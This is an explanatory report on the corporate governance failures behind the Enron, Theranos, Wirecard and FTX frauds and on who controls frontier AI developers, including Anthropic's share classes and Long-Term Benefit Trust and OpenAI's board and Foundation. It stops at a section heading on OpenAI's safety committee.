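# Governance conditions shared by the Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and FTX frauds, and their presence at frontier AI developers

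## What happened at Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and FTX?

Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and FTX collapsed between 2001 and 2022, each after investors learned that central claims about its business were false. Their businesses had little in common. Enron traded energy in Texas, Theranos tested blood in California, Wirecard processed card payments near Munich, and FTX ran a cryptocurrency exchange from the Bahamas. Any resemblance lies in their governance, meaning who controlled the company, who had the job of checking on those people, and how much outsiders could see. A governance condition is a lasting feature of a company's control or oversight that makes misconduct easier to commit or harder to detect, such as a founder whom the board cannot dismiss. These conditions are not themselves misconduct, and many honest companies have several of them.

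The same conditions may exist at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies raise very large sums based on technology that outsiders find hard to assess. That is reason enough to check for these conditions, without presuming that anyone there has committed fraud.

Most large companies have a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions on the owners' behalf. German law divides this role between a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines the yearly accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Auditors check samples rather than every transaction, and they use confirmations from third parties such as banks. The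 company they examine pays their fee. A securities regulator is a public authority that enforces the rules on what companies must tell investors. In the United States this is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in Germany it is the financial supervisor BaFin. A regulator can investigate and impose penalties, but it does not vouch for a company's accounts, and prosecutors handle criminal charges.

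### Enron

Enron formed in 1985 when two gas pipeline companies merged, and Kenneth Lay ran it for most of its history. During the 1990s Jeffrey Skilling, a former management consultant, turned it into a trading company that bought and sold contracts for the future delivery of gas and electricity. It reported revenue of about $100 billion for 2000, which put it among the ten largest companies in the United States.

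Much of Enron's reported profit depended on mark-to-market accounting, which records a deal's expected future profit at once. Suppose a trader signs a ten-year contract to supply gas and expects it to earn $10 million a year. Conventional accounting records $10 million of profit each year as the gas is delivered. Mark-to-market accounting records the present value of the whole contract on the day of signing, which is about $67 million when discounted at 8 percent a year. Later years then add little profit, so a company that wants to show growth must keep signing more and larger deals, and the cash may arrive years after the profit is recorded.

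The method is legal and works tolerably well for contracts with quoted market prices. SEC staff accepted it for Enron's gas trading in 1992. But long or unusual deals had no market price, so Enron's own employees estimated their value. In 2000 Enron agreed with the video rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films over the internet for 20 years. Enron booked roughly $110 million of profit from the venture, which had reached only test households in a few cities when the partners abandoned it in 2001.

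Enron's executives also kept debts and losses off its accounts through partnerships, several of them run by the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In October 2001 the company announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. A few weeks later it withdrew nearly $600 million of profit it had reported for 1997 to 2000. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Enron's market value had been more than $60 billion at the end of 2000, and within a year its shares sold for less than a dollar. Employees lost savings as well as jobs, because more than half the money in the company's retirement plan was in Enron shares.

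Fastow pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received six years in prison. In May 2006 a jury convicted Lay and Skilling of conspiracy and fraud. Lay died that July, before sentencing, and the court vacated his conviction, as American courts ordinarily did when a defendant died before he could appeal. Skilling's sentence of just over 24 years was cut to 14 after the Supreme Court rejected part of the prosecution's legal theory, and he left custody in 2019. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict in 2005, by which time the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

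### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford University at 19 and founded Theranos in 2003. She told investors, business partners and journalists that the company could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, more cheaply than laboratories that draw whole tubes from a vein. The pharmacy chain Walgreens began offering the tests in its stores in 2013. Investors soon valued Theranos, which never sold shares to the public, at about $9 billion.

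According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, Theranos's own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's menu. Staff ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which they had modified to take fingertip samples. Those machines needed more blood than a fingertip yields, so staff diluted the samples, which made the results less reliable. The SEC also alleged that Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014. The company's operations brought in a little over $100,000 that year.

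Theranos began to decline in October 2015, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of the company. Federal inspectors then found problems in its California laboratory that they judged an immediate danger to patients, and Theranos voided two years of results from its own device. The company had raised more than $700 million by the time it dissolved in September 2018.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts, all concerning investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three more. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts against him, including those concerning patients. Holmes was sentenced to 11 years and three months in prison, and Balwani to almost 13 years. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025, along with an order to repay $452 million. Holmes and Balwani had argued that the amount should not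 be based on the full sums invested, but the judges said the investors had lost everything they put in, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026).

In 2025 Holmes asked the president to commute her sentence, which would shorten it but leave her conviction standing. The Justice Department listed the request as pending in January 2026, when her official release date was 30 December 2031. She was still in prison in late November 2026, when her partner, Billy Evans, publicly appealed for her release, according to TMZ's *Elizabeth Holmes' Partner Billy Evans Makes Thanksgiving Plea for Her Release* (2026). She may leave prison well before 2031 even without clemency. *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House Next Year* (Lindsay, 2026) reported that her victims had been notified that she will move on 23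 August 2027 to a halfway house in Texas, a supervised residence where she would serve the rest of her term.

### Wirecard

Wirecard handled card payments for online merchants, which in its early years were largely gambling and pornography sites. Markus Braun led the company from 2002, and Jan Marsalek later became chief operating officer. In September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, with a market value of about €24 billion.

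A large share of Wirecard's reported profit came from countries where it had no licence of its own. It told investors that partner companies in places such as Dubai and the Philippines processed the payments there and owed it a commission. The commission supposedly went into trust accounts, which a trustee held on Wirecard's behalf as a reserve to cover customers' refunds if merchants failed. Wirecard therefore reported a growing cash balance that had never passed through a bank account it operated itself. The evidence for this cash consisted of letters and statements from trustees and, supposedly, from banks.

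By the end of 2019 the deposits Wirecard reported had reached €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The *Financial Times* had questioned the company's Asian business for years. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that the deposit documents were false, and EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the money probably did not exist. Three days later it became the first DAX company to file for insolvency.

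Estimates of the damage at Wirecard depend on which losses are counted. Prosecutors charged that banks and bond investors had lent €3.1 billion on the basis of false accounts. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) put the total at around €24 billion, which is close to the company's peak market value and so presumably consists mostly of lost share value. About 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

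Wirecard is the only one of the four cases in which the criminal courts have not yet ruled on the people at the top. Braun's trial opened in Munich in December 2022. He is charged with fraud, breach of trust, false accounting and market manipulation. His co-defendants are Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary and became the prosecution's main witness, and Stephan von Erffa, the former head of accounting. Bellenhaus has testified that the partner business was invented. Braun denies the charges. His lawyers argue that the business was real and that Marsalek and others diverted the proceeds without his knowledge.

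In September 2026 the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless, in an interim assessment that does not bind their verdict, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). In October, in ntv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026), Braun spoke publicly about Marsalek for the first time since the arrest and expressed regret over his dealings with him. By November Braun had spent more than six years in pre-trial detention, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

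After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Before then, the prosecutors will recommend sentences and Braun plans to spend a whole day on his closing statement, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

Marsalek flew from Austria to Belarus on 19 June 2020, the day after EY's refusal became public, and remains a fugitive. British prosecutors in a separate espionage case said he was in Russia and had directed a spy ring from there. No court has tried him on the spying allegations or the Wirecard charges.

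In 2022 a civil court in Munich declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void, and in 2023 a court in Singapore jailed two former finance employees of Wirecard's Asian business for helping to take money from it. The falsity of the accounts is therefore no longer just an allegation, but Braun's knowledge of it and his part in it are still only alleged.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Customers deposited dollars or cryptocurrency and traded on the exchange, which earned a fee on each trade. FTX told customers that they still owned their deposits and could withdraw them at any time. By early 2022 investors valued the company at $32 billion, and celebrities such as the quarterback Tom Brady promoted it.

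Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that bet on cryptocurrencies for its own profit. In its first years FTX had trouble opening bank accounts, so customers who wanted to deposit dollars often wired them to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers with their deposits, but Alameda held the money and could spend it. Alameda also had secret privileges in FTX's software that let it draw on other customers' assets. In both cases, customers who logged in still saw their full balance, and the shortfall could stay hidden as long as only a small share of them tried to withdraw their money at the same time.

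When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, and Alameda repaid them largely with FTX customers' money. In early November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's weak finances, and customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars. FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy three days later. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Most of this was money that people had handed over and could not get back, so it measures harm more directly than the fall in market value at Enron or Wirecard.

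A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Three colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, received two years in prison, while Wang and the engineer Nishad Singh received no prison time. Ryan Salame, another executive, pleaded guilty to campaign-finance and money-transmission offences and received seven and a half years.

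Since then, Bankman-Fried has mainly argued that FTX was short of cash but not insolvent, so customers would eventually have got their money back. The bankruptcy seems to give this some support, because its administrators recovered enough to promise most customers more than 100 percent of their claims. But they valued those claims at November 2022 prices, near the bottom of the market, so a customer who had held bitcoin missed the later rise. And some of the money came from selling Alameda investments that happened to gain value.

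On appeal, Bankman-Fried objected that the trial judge had kept evidence of this kind from the jury. The appeals court rejected the objection in June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court reasoned that obtaining money through a material falsehood is fraud even if the deceiver does not intend the victim to lose money. On that view, the crime was complete once customers' money went to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely expected to return it. The judges also found that he was using FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their money was safe.

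A trial judge has separately refused Bankman-Fried a new trial. He applied for a presidential pardon the week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the forfeiture, which he calls a "crushing fine", according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. Neither request had freed him by early December 2026, and the conviction stands unless the Supreme Court overturns it.

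### The AI developers and the stock market

Enron and Wirecard were listed on stock exchanges, while Theranos and FTX were private. Listed companies must publish audited accounts at regular intervals, disclose important risks and report dealings with their own directors. Outsiders can also bet against the shares, which gives them a reason to look for trouble. None of this prevented the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, but sceptics could test the published figures. Outsiders had far less information about Theranos and FTX.

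Of the frontier AI developers considered here (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), some are publicly listed and others are not. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has long been listed. DeepMind itself has no listed shares or separate public accounts in the United States, so investors see its finances mainly as part of a much larger group's. Meta, which develops its AI models in-house, has been listed since 2012.

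Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, joined them on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

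OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, before the public sees it. It does not commit the company to sell shares. OpenAI had not set a date, and it said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), that it had plans that are "likely easier as a private company". Its valuation at the time was $852 billion.

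Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, as a separate company in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired it in February 2026 and filed for a public offering that May. Whoever controls SpaceX therefore also controls xAI, and anyone who buys SpaceX shares is investing in a rocket business, a satellite internet service and an AI developer together.

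## Who controlled the four companies, and who controls the AI developers?

Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried at FTX could outvote all the other shareholders in their companies, but Markus Braun at Wirecard and Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling at Enron could not. Only two of the four companies therefore had a founder with voting control, which is a common explanation for these frauds.

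Shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Anyone with more than half the votes can usually replace a director who turns against them. Founders rarely own half the shares once a company is large, so many keep control through dual-class stock, in which investors' shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry more, often ten.

### Votes at the four companies

Between 2013 and 2015, Holmes received shares with extra votes that gave her "almost complete voting control", according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018). She also chaired the board. From 2009 to 2016 she and Ramesh Balwani were the only senior executives, so no one else of similar rank could take a concern to the directors. Investors gained a veto over new shares and bylaw changes only in 2017, after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the company. Holmes gave up her extra votes in March 2018 in a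 settlement with the SEC, without admitting or denying the allegations. She remained chief executive until that June, more than two and a half years after the *Journal*'s first article.

Bankman-Fried owned most of FTX and about 90 percent of Alameda, and his co-founder Gary Wang owned the rest of Alameda. Venture capital firms had put almost $2 billion into FTX, but their stakes were too small to outvote him. He left on 11 November 2022, when he signed FTX over to John Ray, a restructuring specialist, hours before it filed for bankruptcy. Lawyers and colleagues had urged him to sign, but no shareholder could have forced him to.

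Lay and Skilling each owned only a small fraction of Enron, and Braun, Wirecard's largest shareholder, owned about 7 percent. The boards of both companies had the legal power to dismiss their executives. Enron's board replaced Andrew Fastow about a week after the company announced its large loss in October 2001. Wirecard's supervisory board suspended Jan Marsalek on the day it became public that EY had refused to approve the accounts, and Braun resigned the next day.

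Voting control thus seems to have had less effect on whether a deception could begin than on how long a leader could stay in charge after it was exposed. Four cases are weak evidence for this. Enron and Wirecard also ran out of money within weeks, which would have ended their leaders' control anyway, while Theranos still had cash.

### Power without votes

In 1932, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how managers who own few shares can still run a company almost as if they owned it. When thousands of people each hold a small stake, none gains much by paying for a campaign against the managers. The board is supposed to oversee the managers instead, but it depends on them in several ways.

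Outside directors depend largely on executives for information. They have other jobs, meet a few times a year and mostly read papers the executives have prepared. An Enron director who doubted the profit on a long contract had only the staff's own estimate to go by. At Wirecard, Marsalek handled much of the contact with the partner companies in Asia that supposedly earned the profit, so people who wanted evidence about those partners largely had to ask him.

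A chief executive also chooses the senior managers, influences their bonuses and often has a strong say in who joins the board. At Enron, committees of managers regularly ranked employees against one another, and those at the bottom risked losing their jobs. The sponsor of a deal could later help rank an analyst who had questioned it.

Success makes a leader harder to challenge. *Fortune* named Enron the most innovative large company in America six years in a row. Braun had turned Wirecard from a small payments firm into a member of the DAX. A director who opposed either company's leaders would have seemed to be putting the share price at risk on little more than a suspicion.

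OpenAI is a more recent example, though there has been no finding of fraud. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He had no votes to resist with. But employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

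So a weaker version of the claim, that a few executives dominated each company whether or not they controlled the votes, does fit all four. But executives at most large companies, including honest ones, have better information than their directors, choose their subordinates and benefit from past success. Finding this kind of power at all four is therefore much less informative than finding voting control at all four would have been.

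### Musk, Zuckerberg and the founders of Google

Among the AI developers, one person controls SpaceX, another controls Meta, and two people together control Alphabet. Groups hold power at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the early 2020s he held less than half of SpaceX's equity but more than three quarters of its votes. The company's 2026 share offering concentrated power with him, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. A shareholder with such a majority chooses the directors, and only they could dismiss Musk as chief executive, so in practice he cannot be removed without his consent. Holmes held a similar position at Theranos, although SpaceX has to publish audited accounts and Theranos did not.

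Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta. In recent years he has held roughly 60 percent of the votes with about 13 percent of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. He too can replace any director.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through the same kind of stock. Neither has a majority alone, and they handed over the chief executive's job in 2019. Alphabet's management can replace the head of Google DeepMind as it could any other division head.

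### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the SEC before its public offering, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
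| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions and fills three of the seven board seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds one of those three, and his sister Daniela, the president, holds another and chairs the board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust fills the other four, although one of its choices needs additional approval.

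Unlike the ten-vote stock at Meta and Alphabet, the Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the votes however many shares Anthropic issues. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or about 53 percent. If the company issues new stock and the founder's stake falls to 8 percent, the founder's share of the votes drops to about 47 percent, and the founder loses majority control.

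Anthropic's founders can also give away most of their wealth without losing control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing. Together, their shares come to roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to donate 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the equity but still a majority of the general vote.

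The founders' company has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to cast the Class F votes, so any four members can control them, as Wise noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If no majority agrees, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, and ordinary investors may decide the outcome.

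A founder drops out of this group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Before then, two people could hold control, because they would be a majority of a group of three. After the share lapses, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders would then need several elections to replace all the directors they choose.

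The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to check both founders and investors. Anthropic created it in 2023 and designed it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Four were in place in October 2026: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Their power comes from choosing directors. They do not manage the company or set its strategy, as Popular AI explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). As four of the seven directors, the trust's appointees could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if the other three objected. No body has that power over Musk or Zuckerberg.

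The trust has that majority only when all four of its seats are filled. One was vacant in early October 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he could have on most other matters.

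The trustees' independence is also open to doubt. The founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of new appointments to the board's nominating committee, which includes co-founder Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does give a founder the chance to object before an appointment is final.

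### How shareholders can override the trust

The trust's original design already let a large enough majority of stockholders change its rules without the trustees' consent. Trustees and stockholders could also change them jointly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the stockholders' power a failsafe that protects them if the trustees act badly. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

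They did not give the size of that majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this a central complaint. Without the number, outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could disable the trust. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, now own Class N stock, so they cannot take part in general votes.

The power to override the trust has instead moved towards people inside Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board that had dismissed him, and Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it tried to remove a popular founder. Employees might well resist a founder who had clearly abandoned the company's mission, however.

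### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, but it has the right to appoint and remove every director regardless of the size of its stake. OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

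On paper, the Foundation's power goes further than that of Anthropic's trust, which does not choose the whole board. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if they used their power to remove the company's directors, they would often be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worried that people in both roles would find it hard to ignore the potential profits.

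Two Foundation directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and no shareholder can vote them out. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take a charity to court if it neglects its purpose, but they do not pick its board.

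### The arguments over founder control

Supporters of founder control argue that stock market investors often want quick returns, and that a founder who cannot lose a vote can resist that pressure. For example, an AI developer might need to delay a profitable model because it is dangerous. Anthropic has warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. It cites its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not to build image and video generators.

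Those choices are weak evidence for the Class F share, because Anthropic made them before the share existed. But Anthropic was private then and had not yet faced the stock market. The trust also already protects most of the board from investors. The Class F share adds founder control over shareholder proposals and over three board seats that the trust cannot fill.

Stock market returns offer some support for dual-class companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with dual-class stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Lichtenberg also notes that the companies investors most want to own are especially likely to have dual-class stock. Founders of promising companies may be able to demand it, in which case the voting structure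 did not cause the returns. Three years of share prices are also weak evidence of honesty, because a successful deception raises the price until someone discovers it.

The main argument against founder control is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. Shareholders pressed Meta for years about children's safety, but Zuckerberg held enough votes that they could not win without him. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. If shareholders had held equal votes, they would have had a chance of forcing a change, though they might still have failed because large funds often support management.

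Spreading control over several people reduces this danger somewhat. Musk or Zuckerberg can act alone, while at Anthropic four founders must agree before they can use the Class F share. But those founders are not independent of one another. Two are siblings, and the group left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed united since, so they may rarely disagree on the questions where a second opinion would matter most.

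## Why did the boards not stop it, and are AI developers' boards stronger?

A board can stop a dishonest executive only if its members learn what is happening, understand it, ask about it and have the power to act. The four boards failed at different points. Enron's directors heard repeated warnings about the accounting and did not pursue them. Theranos's directors knew too little about laboratories to judge what Elizabeth Holmes told them. Wirecard's supervisory board received false evidence and for years had few means of testing it. FTX hardly had a working board, and no director could have overruled its majority owner. These failures call for different remedies. Adding financial experts to Enron's board, for example, would have done little, because it already had several.

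### What Enron's directors knew

Enron's board differed from those in a 1999 study of 200 companies with fraudulent accounts, which found that insiders tended to dominate the boards and that audit committees rarely met. In 2001 all of Enron's 15 directors except Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling came from outside the management. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, had taught accounting and run Stanford's business school. Another committee member, the British politician Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant.

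The fullest account of what the directors knew is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which drew on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents. The report describes an audit committee meeting in London in February 1999 at which Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the directors a one-page list of accounting issues, each with at least one "high" risk rating. David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge, had written on his own copy that many of the practices "push limits". A colleague who attended later confirmed through his lawyer that the group had discussed this. Andersen did not recommend any change, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001.

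The directors had other warnings. They gave approval three times for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run partnerships that did business with Enron. In October 2000 managers showed the finance committee that about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion of assets was held by affiliates outside its accounts. Revenue rose from $40 billion to $100 billion in a year, and apparently no director asked how. In April 2001 the board learned that 64 percent of the company's investment portfolio was "troubled" or performing below expectations.

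Enron's board worked in a way that made hard questions unlikely. The full board normally met five times a year, for an hour or two each time. The directors did not routinely meet without managers present, and they could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. Enron paid each of them about $350,000 in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies. Some also had separate financial ties to Enron or Lay. For example, Wakeham had a consulting contract with Enron, and the company and Lay gave money to a cancer centre that two of the directors had led. The Senate subcommittee concluded that such ties had compromised the board's independence. But directors without them seem to have challenged managers just as rarely, so the ties can explain only part of the board's failure to object.

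All 13 directors denied failing in their duties and said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and Enron's law firm. John Duncan, the former executive committee chairman (not the Andersen partner of the same surname), testified that managers and auditors had known about the problems and kept them from the board. Herbert Winokur, the former finance chairman, called a directorship a "part-time job" and argued that directors were not to blame for what others had concealed from them. Jaedicke recalled that Andersen had usually expressed comfort with the transactions, even in sessions without management.

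This defence is partly persuasive. The subcommittee accepted that managers had misled the board in some instances. High-risk accounting is not necessarily fraud, and the directors had an expert firm's opinion that the accounts followed the rules. But the subcommittee's main charge was that the directors had known about the risks and done little to check them, and the managers' concealment does not answer that charge. Enron's own board commissioned an investigation led by William Powers, a law school dean, which concluded that a more vigilant board could have prevented the abuses or caught them earlier.

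### The boards of Theranos, Wirecard and FTX

Theranos's directors were more famous than Enron's and much less suited to the job. By 2014 they included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, two former senators, a retired admiral and retired Marine general James Mattis. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a transplant surgeon, and William Foege had run the Centers for Disease Control, but no director had made a career in laboratory testing.

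Theranos's value depended on whether its device could measure substances in a few drops of blood as accurately as a standard machine. The usual test is to run the same patients' samples on both and compare the results. A laboratory specialist would have asked for those comparisons early on, but a retired diplomat might not have known to ask.

Lack of expertise was only part of the problem. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he had believed Theranos was running its tests on its own device and had not known how much it used other manufacturers' machines. A director without scientific training could have understood that fact if the company had disclosed it.

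In 2008, an earlier Theranos board resolved to replace Holmes as chief executive after two executives warned that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. She talked the directors out of it in about two hours, and the two executives soon lost their jobs. Those directors had enough information and power to remove her. By the time Shultz and the others could have reached the same conclusion, Holmes had the votes to replace them. Theranos set up an advisory board with specialists in laboratory medicine only in 2016, after the scandal had broken.

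Wirecard's supervisory board had only three members for years, and it did not form an audit committee until 2019, several months after the company joined the DAX. An audit committee is a small group of directors who examine the accounts in detail and deal directly with the auditor. German law did not yet require one. One supervisory board member, the former investment banker Tina Kleingarn, left at the end of 2017, unhappy with the company's governance.

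In October 2019, after further articles in the *Financial Times*, the supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that most of the profit from Wirecard's partner companies was real, because it had not received the necessary documents. The supervisory board planned changes to the management but left Markus Braun as chief executive. He resigned more than seven weeks later, after EY refused to approve the accounts.

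In the supervisory board's defence, it is fair to say that the false bank documents also fooled EY, whose job was to check them. But the board's members could have asked why so much of the company's cash was with trustees in Asia without having to spot a forgery. After April 2020 they also knew that a second accounting firm had tried and failed to confirm the business. Until then they were probably held back mainly by being badly informed and poorly equipped, but their failure in the last few weeks looks more like reluctance to act.

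The directors of FTX's main company were Sam Bankman-Fried, another executive and a lawyer in Antigua. John Ray, who took over FTX in the bankruptcy, told the court that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Investors knew that oversight was weak but invested anyway. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm had invested $278 million, testified that Bankman-Fried had resisted putting investors on the board. As a result, no outside investor had a director's right to see the internal accounts. A director who found out about Alameda's borrowing could have resigned or gone to the authorities, but could not have dismissed Bankman-Fried.

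### OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a step the other boards had failed to take, and most of its members lost their seats as a result. The six members were Altman, his fellow OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders voted for the removal. They sat on the board of a non-profit, so no shareholder could vote them out, and formally their decision was final.

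In practice the directors' power depended on people who had no vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors gave way because OpenAI would have had little ability to develop AI without its staff.

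The directors had also weakened their position by giving staff no examples of the lack of candour they alleged. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. A board with a detailed public case might have done better. The episode therefore shows that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can still fail to remove one, but it is weaker evidence of how often that would happen.

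Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, these directors also had trouble finding out what the company was doing, even though three of its leaders sat on the board.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors, according to NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI's Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle*. They were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. They brought experience of running large organisations to a board that had lost Toner, who studied AI policy, and Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine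 learning, joined later that year.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards and its safety committee

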